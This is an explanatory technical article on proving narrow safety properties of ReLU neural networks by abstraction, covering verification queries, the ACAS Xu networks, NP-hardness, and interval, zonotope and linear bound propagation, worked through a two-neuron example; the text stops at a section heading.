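# Verifying specific safety properties of neural networks by abstraction

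## What it means to verify a property of a neural network

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network never produces a certain kind of bad output for any input in a stated range. The proof covers even the infinitely many inputs that nobody will test. Much of the interest comes from people who want to use networks to control aircraft and other machines, where a single wrong output can kill people.

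Each proof covers one narrow requirement. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat in a picture. An image classifier therefore can't be checked against a complete definition, but one can still specify particular things that a classifier or a controller must not do. Even a narrow requirement takes a lot of work to prove for a network with hundreds of neurons, and many methods use abstraction to do it. They replace the network, or the exact numbers inside it, with something simpler that may raise false alarms but cannot miss a violation, so if the simpler version meets the requirement, the real network does too.

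### A network with two hidden neurons

A feedforward neural network computes its output in layers. The input layer holds numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Each layer passes its results to the next, ending with the output layer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, so the trained network is a mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same input.

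Most work in this field uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), as the activation function. It leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The rest of the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so without the ReLUs the network would be a single linear formula and easy to verify. The ReLUs make the network's function a surface of many flat pieces that meet at creases.

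A very small network is enough to show most of the ideas. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, and one output, y:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

Both inputs range from −1 to 1. For the input (0.5, −0.2), the first hidden neuron gives 0.3, the second gives 0.7, and the output is 1. For (−0.5, 0.8), the first neuron again gives 0.3, the second receives −1.3 and gives 0, and the output is 0.3.

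Each ReLU outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger, so y always equals the largest of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 and 2·x1. None of these can exceed 2 while both inputs stay between −1 and 1, and the input (1, 0) gives y = 2, so the maximum is 2. This argument is already a verification, and it works because two neurons allow only four combinations of passing a value and giving zero.

### The verification query

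*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) defines a verification query as a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is the network, P is a condition on the input and Q is a condition on the output. The problem is to determine whether some input x satisfies P while the output N(x) satisfies Q.

Q describes the unwanted output, so it is the negation of the property one hopes to prove. If no input that satisfies P produces an output that satisfies Q, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds. If such an input exists, the query is satisfiable (SAT), and the input is a counterexample, a concrete case in which the network violates the property. Some authors, including Albarghouthi, use a precondition and a postcondition instead. The precondition is P, and the postcondition describes the wanted output, so Q is its negation.

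For the small network, P says that x1 and x2 both lie between −1 and 1. Two properties will serve as test cases:

- y ≤ 3.5, which gives the query with Q: y > 3.5
- y ≤ 2.5, which gives the query with Q: y > 2.5

Both properties are true because y never exceeds 2, so both queries are UNSAT. Proving y ≤ 2.5 also proves y ≤ 3.5, but both are useful because they allow different amounts of error. A crude method can overestimate the output by almost 1.5 and still prove y ≤ 3.5, while a proof of y ≤ 2.5 allows an error of only 0.5. The property y ≤ 1.5 is false, so its query is SAT, and (1, 0) is a counterexample.

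Both test cases are safety properties, meaning they require that no input in a specified region produces a specified bad output. The term comes from software, where it means that a program never reaches a bad state, such as one in which a robot exceeds its speed limit.

Real requirements often compare several outputs. Elboher and colleagues reduce these to a query about one output and one threshold by adding a few neurons at the end of the network. For example, if the bad case is that output y2 exceeds y1 or y3, one new neuron computes ReLU(y2 − y1), another computes ReLU(y2 − y3), and a final one adds the two results. The sum is above zero exactly when at least one of the comparisons is true, so the query becomes whether the sum can exceed zero. The extra neurons are usually negligible compared with the size of the network.

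### Why tests cannot prove either property

If someone runs the small network on 10,000 random inputs and never sees an output above 2, the result is consistent with the claim y ≤ 2.5, but also with networks for which the claim is false. For example, we could add a third hidden neuron, h3 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.99), and let y = h1 + h2 + 100·h3. The new neuron gives zero unless x1 + x2 exceeds 1.99, so the altered network agrees with the original everywhere except in a tiny corner near (1, 1). At (1, 1) it outputs 3. Its output exceeds 2.5 for only about three in every million random inputs, so 10,000 random tests would miss all of them about 97 times in 100. If the weight is 200 instead of 100, the output at (1, 1) is 4, and y ≤ 3.5 fails as well.

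More tests do not fix this, because the corner can always be made smaller. The weights of the original network do show that it has no such corner, but an argument from the weights is a proof, and the 10,000 runs add nothing to it. Testing on a finite set of inputs is still the standard practice, as Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*. It is good at finding faults, because a single bad input shows that a property is false, but no finite number of good inputs can show that the property is true.

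### Soundness, completeness and over-approximation

A verifier is a program that tries to answer a query. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. A program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound but useless. Unsoundness is still worse than incompleteness, because a false proof may lead someone to deploy a dangerous network, while an inconclusive answer leaves the user no worse off than before.

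Many practical verifiers are sound by design but incomplete. They return one of three results: the property holds, a counterexample, or "unknown". Complete verifiers for ReLU networks also exist. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) described an influential early one and proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so in practice the running time can grow very quickly as networks get larger. Abstraction is used mainly to reduce this running time.

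An over-approximation is a simpler description that includes every behaviour of the real network and possibly some it does not have. For a property of the form y ≤ c, the simpler description can be a function N̄ (read "N-bar") that never lies below the network: N(x) ≤ N̄(x) for every input x that satisfies P. For the small network one such function is

N̄(x1, x2) = x1 + 2.

The output y is always 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 2·x1, and none of these exceeds x1 + 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The new function, x1 + 2, contains no ReLU and does not depend on x2.

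If N̄ never violates the property, neither does N. The proof takes two lines:

1. Suppose N̄(x) ≤ c for every x that satisfies P.
2. Then N(x) ≤ N̄(x) ≤ c for every such x, so no input satisfies both P and N(x) > c, and the query is UNSAT.

The largest value of x1 + 2 is 3, and 3 is below 3.5. That proves y ≤ 3.5 for the real network.

The converse is false, as the property y ≤ 2.5 shows. At the input (1, 0), the function N̄ gives 3, which violates the property, but the real network gives 2, which satisfies it. The input (1, 0) is a spurious counterexample, a violation that exists in the abstraction but not in the real network. A failed proof on the abstraction therefore doesn't settle whether the real network satisfies the property. Checking a suspect input takes only one run of the real network. If the real output also violates the property, the property is false. If it doesn't, the property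 may still be false at another input, and the usual next step is refinement, which means making the abstraction more exact and trying again.

An over-approximation can also be a set of values. Singh and colleagues give the example of two neurons whose joint values are either (0, 1) or (3, −9). A simple way to describe both cases is to record a range for each neuron, 0 to 3 for the first and −9 to 1 for the second. This description is sound because the ranges contain both real cases, but they also contain (1, 0), which never occurs. If a rule forbids (1, 0), an analysis that uses only the ranges will raise a false alarm.

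### From computer programs to neural networks

*Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) set out a general theory of abstraction for ordinary computer programs before the idea was applied to neural networks. An abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. For instance, it might keep only the sign of each number. Signs are enough for multiplication, because a negative number times a positive one is always negative. But a negative number plus a positive one could be negative or positive, so the analysis has to allow for both. The theory gives conditions under which the results hold for the real program.

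For programs in general, a tool that is sound and always finishes must raise some false alarms. A later overview page on Patrick Cousot's website, also titled *Abstract Interpretation*, explains that complete tools are impossible in this general case because the problem is undecidable, though tools for particular families of programs and properties have been used in industry with very few false alarms. A feedforward ReLU network is easier to verify in principle because it has no loops and a complete method exists, though it can be slow.

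*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) first applied abstraction to a neural network, one with three hidden neurons. The network predicted one coordinate of the tip of a robot arm from the angles of the arm's six joints. The 141 training examples came from a simulator, and in all of them the coordinate lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, the range that Pulina and Tacchella considered safe. The property to verify was that the prediction stays within this range for all joint angles. The network was accurate by ordinary standards, with a typical error of 2.4 centimetres.

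The network's activation function was the logistic function, a smooth S-shaped curve that is hard for solvers to handle. Pulina and Tacchella enclosed the curve in a staircase of boxes. Given a range of inputs, the resulting abstract network returned a range guaranteed to contain every output of the real one. A solver then looked for inputs whose output range went beyond the limits. When it found some, the tool ran a matching concrete input through the real network. If the real output stayed within the limits, the violation was spurious, and the tool made the boxes about a tenth narrower and started again.

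Although the network's average error was low, the tool found real inputs that pushed its prediction beyond 0.55 metres. The tightest range the tool could prove was −0.575 to 0.575 metres, about 64% wider than intended.

In the same experiments, making the abstraction more exact made verification much slower. With boxes 0.5 wide, the solver took 0.13 seconds to prove that the prediction stays within 0.65 metres of zero. Proving the same bound took 30 seconds with boxes a tenth as wide and about 27 hours with boxes a hundredth as wide. Starting with coarse boxes and refining them only if the proof fails therefore saves time.

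Progress beyond networks with three hidden neurons was slow. According to Katz and colleagues, by 2017 dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Their own test case was far larger and has since become a standard one for verifiers.

### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It issues an advisory on whether and how to turn when another aircraft (the intruder) comes near. The original design looked up the advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so an early prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs, which are the distance and angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The time until the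 aircraft lose their vertical separation and the previous advisory determine which of the 45 networks to use. Every network has 300 hidden ReLU neurons in six layers and gives a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left or weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers use the highest. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient for the networks, because their inputs vary continuously and a faulty advisory could lie between any two of the tested encounters.

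## Why a narrow property is easier to verify than full correctness

Katz and colleagues proved that an ACAS Xu network always advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. This claim is much weaker than saying the network always gives the right advice. It is easier to prove partly because it can be written down precisely, which is hard to do for full correctness. Narrow properties also often concern a small part of the input space and limit a single output quantity, and many hold by a comfortable margin. Each of these features reduces the work in a different way, though a narrow property can still be very hard to verify in the worst case.

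### Full correctness has no specification

A sorting program has a complete specification: the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. Anyone can write this without knowing how the program works. Mangal, Nori and Orso point out in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that people use neural networks exactly when they have no such specification. These users have examples of inputs paired with the right outputs, but the examples don't specify what should happen at any other input. A verifier needs a condition Q that describes the unwanted outputs, and nobody can supply one for "the network labels some photograph wrongly", even with faster computers.

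A partial requirement avoids the problem because it uses only things that people can express as conditions on numbers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's yearly competition, in which each test case consists of a network, a time limit and a property with one condition on the input and one on the output. A typical input condition takes an image of a handwritten digit and allows every pixel to change slightly. The output condition is that a digit other than the one shown gets the highest score. To write this property for a 7, a person needs only an image known to show a 7 and the assumption that tiny changes to the pixels leave it a 7, rather than a definition of what a 7 looks like.

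### A small input region fixes most neurons

When both inputs of the small network range from −1 to 1, the incoming value of each hidden neuron ranges from −2 to 2. Both neurons are therefore unstable, meaning each can either pass its value on or output zero, so a verifier has to consider all four combinations.

Suppose a property concerns only inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.25 and 0.25. Then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between 0.25 and 1.25. Both neurons always receive a positive value and pass it on, so only one of the four cases can occur and y = 2·x1. The largest output is therefore 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5 without any abstraction.

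A network with k unstable neurons has at most 2^k cases to check (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025). Ten unstable neurons allow up to about a thousand cases, and a hundred allow up to about 10^30. Every neuron that becomes stable halves this maximum. Once the verifier has fixed the state of every unstable neuron, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming can settle the case quickly.

The number of unstable neurons is zero at a single input and rises in steps as the region grows. *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (2022) illustrates this on a small network. The same happens in our example if both inputs vary by up to d in either direction from (0.75, 0.25). Both neurons are stable up to d = 0.25, h2 becomes unstable beyond that, and h1 also becomes unstable beyond d = 0.5.

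For larger networks, finding exactly which neurons are stable is itself NP-hard, according to *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023). Verifiers therefore compute approximate limits on each neuron's incoming value and treat the neuron as unstable if those limits allow both positive and negative values. Loose limits make some stable neurons look unstable, so the verifier has to consider cases that never occur.

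Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how much the small region helps. Their verifier introduces a yes/no variable for each ReLU that it can't show to be stable, then passes the problem to a general-purpose solver. They tested it on a network with 4,804 ReLUs that recognises handwritten digits, and asked whether changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change the network's answer. On average, only about 121 of the ReLUs needed a yes/no variable.

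They then ran the same queries but computed the limits on the neurons as if the input could be any image, and used the small region only in the final search. The average search time rose from 0.08 seconds to 56 seconds, and the average number of subproblems the solver explored rose from about 2 to 650. Since the queries were the same, the difference comes from the tighter limits that the small region puts on the neurons.

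In the first of these runs, 121 unstable neurons could produce more than 10^36 cases, yet the solver explored only about two subproblems on average. A solver can often rule out a huge number of cases at once, so the actual work can be far below the limit of 2^k cases.

Tjeng and colleagues also compared networks that differed in size and training:

| Network | ReLUs in total | Possibly unstable | Average time |
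|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, trained to minimise a proven bound on the worst-case error | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Same architecture, trained on deliberately misleading images | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Larger convolutional, trained like the first | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small fully connected, trained with a different proven bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to verification time, since the smallest network took the longest. The number of unstable ReLUs is a better guide but still an imperfect one, because the network with 298 took more than twice as long as the one with 546. A small region also does not guarantee few unstable ReLUs. The networks in the first two rows have the same architecture and were checked for the same size of pixel change, but their training resulted in very different numbers of unstable ReLUs.

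How hard a query is to verify also depends on how many inputs affect the result. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) ran five verifiers on 225 queries they had built to have known answers, and on two existing sets of queries. The share of unstable neurons had little effect on how often verifiers ran out of time when the result depended on only a few inputs, but verifiers struggled when it depended on many. In one of the existing sets, at most two of the five verifiers solved each of seven consecutive queries, all of which depended on the equivalent of more than 1,000 inputs.

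### Only one output quantity needs a limit

An abstraction that describes everything a network does would have to be accurate everywhere. To prove y ≤ 3.5, an abstraction only has to stay above the network's output and below 3.5. The function x1 + 2 from the previous section does this, even though it exceeds the real output by at least 1 at every input and by 2 at (0, 0). It gives no lower limit on y, but the property doesn't need one.

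Real networks usually have several outputs, and a verifier can often rule out most of them early. If the highest possible score for the digit 3 is below the lowest possible score for the digit 7, the network can't classify any input in the region as a 3, so the verifier can ignore that output. Tjeng and colleagues could rule out an average of 6.6 of the ten digits before the search began in the first network in the table, but only 3.1 in the second and none in the slowest. This may explain part of the difference in time.

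Checking a less detailed property of the outputs can also turn an inconclusive result into a proof. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, give the example of a robot that reads road signs. Suppose an over-approximation shows that the score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3, the score for "yield" lies between 2 and 4, and every other sign scores lower. Because the ranges overlap, the verifier can't determine which of the two signs the network will report. But it can prove that the network will report one of them rather than, for example, a speed limit. That may be enough for the robot's designers if the robot slows down for both signs.

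### The margin decides how coarse the abstraction may be

The test properties y ≤ 3.5 and y ≤ 2.5 hold with margins of 1.5 and 0.5. The function x1 + 2 overestimates the maximum by 1, so it proves the first property but not the second. An abstraction proves a property of this kind exactly when it overestimates the maximum by no more than the margin.

Troxell and colleagues use a similar ratio to predict which queries will be difficult. They estimate the margin by sampling inputs, compute a crude limit on the output with a method that treats each neuron separately, and divide the margin lost by the margin available. In one group of test networks that were simple by the study's other measures of complexity, verifiers slowed down or ran out of time as this ratio grew. For the last 16 queries in one existing set, the ratio was at least 200,000, far higher than for any others in the set. Crude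 limits are useless for those queries, so the verifier has to rely mostly on more exact methods.

The safety requirement sets the threshold, so the user can't choose a large margin. The true margin is also unknown before verification, because computing it means finding the worst output in the region, and sampling gives only an upper bound.

### Why the worst case remains hard

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that linear programming can efficiently answer every query about a network without ReLUs. With ReLUs, even queries made of simple linear conditions are NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none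 exists.

Katz and colleagues proved this by turning a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a verification query. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. An example with two clauses is:

(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C)

The question is whether some choice of true or false for A, B and C makes every clause true. Here, setting A to true and both B and C to false works. With many variables, finding such a choice can be extremely difficult.

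The network has one input for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The encoding then takes three steps:

1. "Not A" becomes 1 − a, which is 0 when a is 1 and 1 when a is 0.
2. A clause with the values q1, q2 and q3 becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3). This is 0 if all three values are 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU gives zero and the result is exactly 1, however many of the others are also 1.
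3. The output adds up the results for all the clauses. It equals the number of clauses exactly when every clause is true.

The query is satisfiable (SAT) if some input makes the output reach the number of clauses, which is 2 in the example. The input a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0 does this, so the query is SAT.

One remaining difficulty is that inputs can also be fractions. If every input is 0.5, the three values in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true and every formula appears to have a solution. Katz and colleagues added neurons to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that these neurons do not work. With a small tolerance e, the neurons compute ReLU(e − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + e) and accept x if the result lies between 0 and e. At x = 0.5 the result is 0, so they accept 0.5.

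Sälzer and Lange replaced this expression with

ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5,

which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. If the query also requires this expression to be zero for every input, then it is SAT exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that answered all such queries quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, so the original conclusion stands.

Sälzer and Lange then showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For the example, the whole query fits into a single formula:

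y = |a − 0.5| + |b − 0.5| + |c − 0.5| − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + b − c − 1)

Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. The first three terms add up to 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1, and each of the last two subtracts a positive amount if its clause is false. So y reaches 1.5 exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. The property that the output stays below 1.5 whenever all inputs lie between 0 and 1 is very simple, but proving the corresponding property for a formula with hundreds of variables may be infeasible. VNN-COMP has a benchmark named SAT ReLU that uses this connection to test verifiers.

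The property is simple to state, but it covers the whole input space, where every neuron in the encoding is unstable. Requiring a controller to be safe from every possible starting state can cause the same difficulty. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because a verifier can then go through all the cases. The same argument works if only the number of unstable ReLUs is limited and the verifier knows which they are, so a small input region can make a query easy.

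Limiting the number of inputs helps less. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each has at most about n^(h·d) flat pieces. This bound is 2^2 = 4 for the small network and roughly 10^51 for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. That is far below the limit of 2^300, or about 10^90, based on the number of neurons alone, but still far too many to check one by one. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of SAT problems, Froese and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can do essentially better than going through the pieces.

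A large margin doesn't rule out hard cases either. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) encodes 3-SAT formulas as networks whose largest output is one third of the number of clauses that can be true together. It is already NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which all clauses can be true together from those in which at most nine-tenths can. With 600 clauses, the largest output is either 200 or at most 180 in these cases, and deciding whether it exceeds 190 is still hard. Small random changes to all the weights do not make the problem easier. The proof concerns networks built to be difficult, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are like this.

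### Whether partial guarantees are worth having

Proving narrow properties, however many, does not prove that a network is correct. Suppose a collision avoidance network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away and "strong left" in all other cases. It satisfies the property at the start of this section. It also satisfies another property that Katz and colleagues proved, that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course. But it would advise "strong left" even when a nearby intruder is on the left.

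Mangal and colleagues raise a similar objection, but they mainly object to requiring that a property hold for every input. They argue that training is partly random, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly everywhere, and that it may be reasonable to call a network robust if it fails only on very unlikely inputs. They prefer to estimate the probability of a violation by combining sampling with symbolic analysis. The altered network in the previous section exceeds 2.5 on about three in a million random inputs, so it might well pass by that standard. Whether it should pass depends on how much harm a failure would do and where the inputs come from. If an attacker can choose the inputs, it matters little how rare the bad ones are in normal use.

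Marzari and colleagues argue that a strict division into safe and unsafe outputs often makes a property too demanding or too permissive, and they propose several levels of safety instead. A proof can't correct a badly chosen property, and they accept that the choice depends on the judgement of the person who writes it.

Partial guarantees can be useful because some failures are so serious that they are worth ruling out even if nothing else about the network is certain. Sälzer and Lange call such safeguards indispensable in applications like autonomous driving, where a verifier could show that a network never produces a particular class of bad outputs. Ladner and colleagues consider formal guarantees essential for certifying safety-critical systems. Neither group claims that these proofs establish full correctness, so the objection that they fall short of it doesn't refute either view.

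I think the reply succeeds where people know the dangerous cases and can describe them in terms of the network's inputs.

ACAS Xu meets both conditions, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and "close and on a collision course" translates into ranges for those numbers. A network that steers a car from camera images receives only pixel brightnesses. Nobody can list the ranges of brightness that correspond to a pedestrian in the road, so even the condition on the input has no specification.

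## Computing output bounds with intervals, zonotopes and linear functions

The function x1 + 2 proves y ≤ 3.5 for the small network, but we have not yet explained how to find it. A verifier needs a procedure that produces such bounds for any network, and the usual one is bound propagation. The verifier starts from the limits on the inputs and computes limits on each layer from those on the previous one until it reaches the output.

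The simplest methods record only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. More detailed methods also record how the neuron depends on the inputs, which takes longer but usually gives tighter bounds.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation records only a range for each neuron. For the small network, with both inputs between −1 and 1, the calculation has three steps:

1. The sum x1 + x2 lies between −1 − 1 = −2 and 1 + 1 = 2. The difference x1 − x2 also lies between −2 and 2.
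2. After the ReLU, h1 and h2 both lie between 0 and 2.
3. The output y = h1 + h2 lies between 0 + 0 = 0 and 2 + 2 = 4.

The interval upper bound of 4 is above both 3.5 and 2.5, so it proves neither test property. The true maximum is only 2. The neuron h1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), where h2 is 0, and h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), where h1 is 0. The neurons share their inputs, but intervals bound each neuron separately and so allow both to be 2 at once.

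For a general layer that computes z = Wx + b, where W holds the weights and b the biases, it is convenient to write each range as a centre c and a radius r. The formulas are

- new centre = Wc + b
- new radius = |W|r

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. A ReLU then turns the range from l to u into the range from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). In the last layer of the small network, both hidden neurons have centre 1 and radius 1 and both weights are 1, so y has centre 2 and radius 2.

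A property that compares two outputs can be easier to prove by bounding their difference than by bounding each output separately. Singh and colleagues consider a network with the same hidden neurons but two outputs, h1 + h2 + 0.5 and 2·h1 − h2 − 1. They ask whether the first output always exceeds the second when x1 lies between 0 and 0.6 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.7. Intervals give 0.6 to 2.3 for the first output and −1.3 to 1.6 for the second. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails. But the difference between the outputs is 1.5 − h1 + 2·h2, and the same analysis gives h1 at most 1.3 and h2 at least 0. The difference is therefore at least 0.2, which proves the property. Subtracting first helps because each hidden neuron then appears only once.

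### Zonotopes

A zonotope analysis records a formula for each neuron instead of a range:

a0 + a1·ε1 + a2·ε2 + … + ar·εr

The a's are fixed numbers, and each noise term ε can take any value from −1 to 1. The formulas for neurons that depend on the same input share a noise term, which preserves the connection between those neurons. The neurons' possible joint values form a zonotope, a flat-sided shape that is symmetric about its centre. The verifier computes a single neuron's range as a0 plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the other a's.

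In the small network, x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so the hidden neurons receive

- z1 = ε1 + ε2
- z2 = ε1 − ε2

These formulas are exact, because adding and scaling noise terms introduces no error. The ReLU is harder. If the incoming value z lies between l and u, there are three cases:

- If l is at least 0, the neuron passes z on and the formula stays the same.
- If u is at most 0, the neuron gives 0.
- Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and its new formula is s·z + m/2 + (m/2)·ε_new, with s = u/(u − l) and m = −l·u/(u − l).

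The last rule encloses the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines, s·z below and s·z + m above. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The new noise term represents the unknown position between the lines.

Both hidden neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so s = 0.5 and m = 1:

- h1 = 0.5 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε2 + 0.5·ε3
- h2 = 0.5 + 0.5·ε1 − 0.5·ε2 + 0.5·ε4
- y = 1 + ε1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4

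The two ε2 terms cancel because the analysis tracks shared inputs. The output lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 1 + 2 = 3. This proves y ≤ 3.5 but not y ≤ 2.5. The remaining error comes from ε3 and ε4, which the inputs determine in the real network but the analysis lets vary freely.

Zonotopes aren't always tighter than intervals. For the small network, their lower limit of −1 is worse than the 0 from intervals, because the lower of the two parallel lines falls below zero. In the two-output example, zonotopes give a lower limit of 0.117 on the difference, compared with 0.2 for intervals. A verifier can run both and keep the better limit each time, which gives 0 to 3 for the small network. RefineZono, a verifier from 2019, combines them this way.

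Zonotopes were first used in verification to analyse ordinary programs. AI2, a verifier that Gehr and colleagues published in 2018, applied them and other shapes to neural networks. It treated the positive and negative cases of each ReLU separately, then joined the results into one shape before moving on to the next neuron. DeepZ, from the same year, introduced the rule with parallel lines. That rule minimises the area between the lines, and a computer can apply it to all the neurons in a layer at once.

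### Linear bounds

The lower line doesn't have to be parallel to the upper one. CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) choose the two lines separately. The methods are mathematically identical, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. For an unstable neuron, they use

λ·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ is any number from 0 to 1. On the range from −2 to 2, the upper line is 0.5·z + 1.

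The verifier starts at the output and substitutes these lines backwards until only the inputs remain:

1. By definition, y = h1 + h2.
2. Each hidden neuron lies below its upper line, so y ≤ (0.5·z1 + 1) + (0.5·z2 + 1).
3. Replacing z1 with x1 + x2 and z2 with x1 − x2 gives y ≤ x1 + 2.
4. Since x1 is at most 1, y ≤ 3.

This produces the bound x1 + 2. If the verifier had stopped at the hidden layer and inserted each neuron's highest value, it would have got 4, as with intervals. Continuing back to the inputs lets the x2 terms cancel before it inserts any values.

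In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution for every layer. When it computes an upper bound and a neuron has a negative coefficient, it uses the neuron's lower line instead of its upper line, since a smaller neuron value then makes the expression larger. For a lower bound, it uses the lower line for positive coefficients and the upper line for negative ones. With λ = 0 for both neurons of the small network, the lower bound is y ≥ 0, so linear bounds alone give the range from 0 to 3.

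### Optimising the lower slopes

DeepPoly usually chooses λ to minimize the area between the lines, setting it to 0 if the range extends further below zero than above it, and to 1 if it extends further above. But minimizing the area for each neuron doesn't always give the tightest bounds on the network's output.

For example, consider the property that y never falls below x1. It is true, because y is at least as large as both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and their average is x1. If the lower slopes of the two hidden neurons are λ1 and λ2, back-substitution gives

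y − x1 ≥ (λ1 + λ2 − 1)·x1 + (λ1 − λ2)·x2.

With both inputs between −1 and 1, the minimum of the right-hand side is −|λ1 + λ2 − 1| − |λ1 − λ2|. If each slope is either 0 or 1, this minimum is −1 for all four combinations, and the proof fails. If both slopes are 0.5, the minimum is 0, which proves the property.

α-CROWN (2021) searches for good slopes with gradient ascent. It calculates how a small change to each slope would affect the final limit, changes all the slopes in the direction that improves it, and repeats. In this example, starting with both slopes at 0, the limit rises steadily from −1 to 0 as the slopes increase to 0.5. The verifier can stop at any time, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound.

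The best verifiers still use linear bounds. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, optimises the slopes of these bounds and combines them with case splitting. It optimises the bounds on intermediate neurons as well as those on the output.

Optimising the lower slopes does not help with y ≤ 2.5, though, because the upper bound on y uses only the upper lines, whose slopes are fixed.

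### What the extra precision costs

In a network with n neurons per layer, an ordinary run needs about n² multiplications per layer, and intervals need about twice as many. Zonotopes need the ordinary number multiplied by the number of noise terms, which grows with every unstable neuron. Back-substitution usually takes the most computation of these methods. According to Singh and colleagues, the computation for one neuron grows with n² and in proportion to the number of layers, so the computation for a whole layer grows with n³.

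In the last hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network, 50 neurons each receive values from 50 others, so an ordinary run needs 2,500 multiplications there. Intervals need about 5,000. If every earlier neuron is unstable, zonotopes need roughly 640,000 and back-substitution about a million. A modern computer can do any of these quickly, and graphics processors can work on many neurons in parallel. But the difference becomes important for layers with thousands of neurons, because the number of multiplications grows with the square of the width for intervals and with the cube for zonotopes and back-substitution.

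Singh and colleagues also describe several newer abstract domains. An abstract domain is a family of shapes together with rules for passing them through a network. Many of them extend zonotopes:

- Octatopes (2023) and hexatopes (2024) add simple constraints between the noise terms. The constraints are restricted enough that a verifier can still compute limits efficiently.
- Polynomial zonotopes multiply noise terms together, which allows curved shapes that follow the network's real outputs more closely.
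- Multi-norm zonotopes can describe an input region with a limit on the total size of all the changes, rather than on each change separately.

Tropical polyhedra represent a ReLU exactly but lose precision on weighted sums of inputs. General polyhedra, the most expressive shapes built from linear constraints, handle weighted sums exactly, but computing the best approximation of a ReLU layer takes exponential time. Some shapes from ordinary program analysis haven't been useful. Octagons, for example, are as imprecise as intervals for weighted sums and take more computation.

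### Smooth functions and softmax

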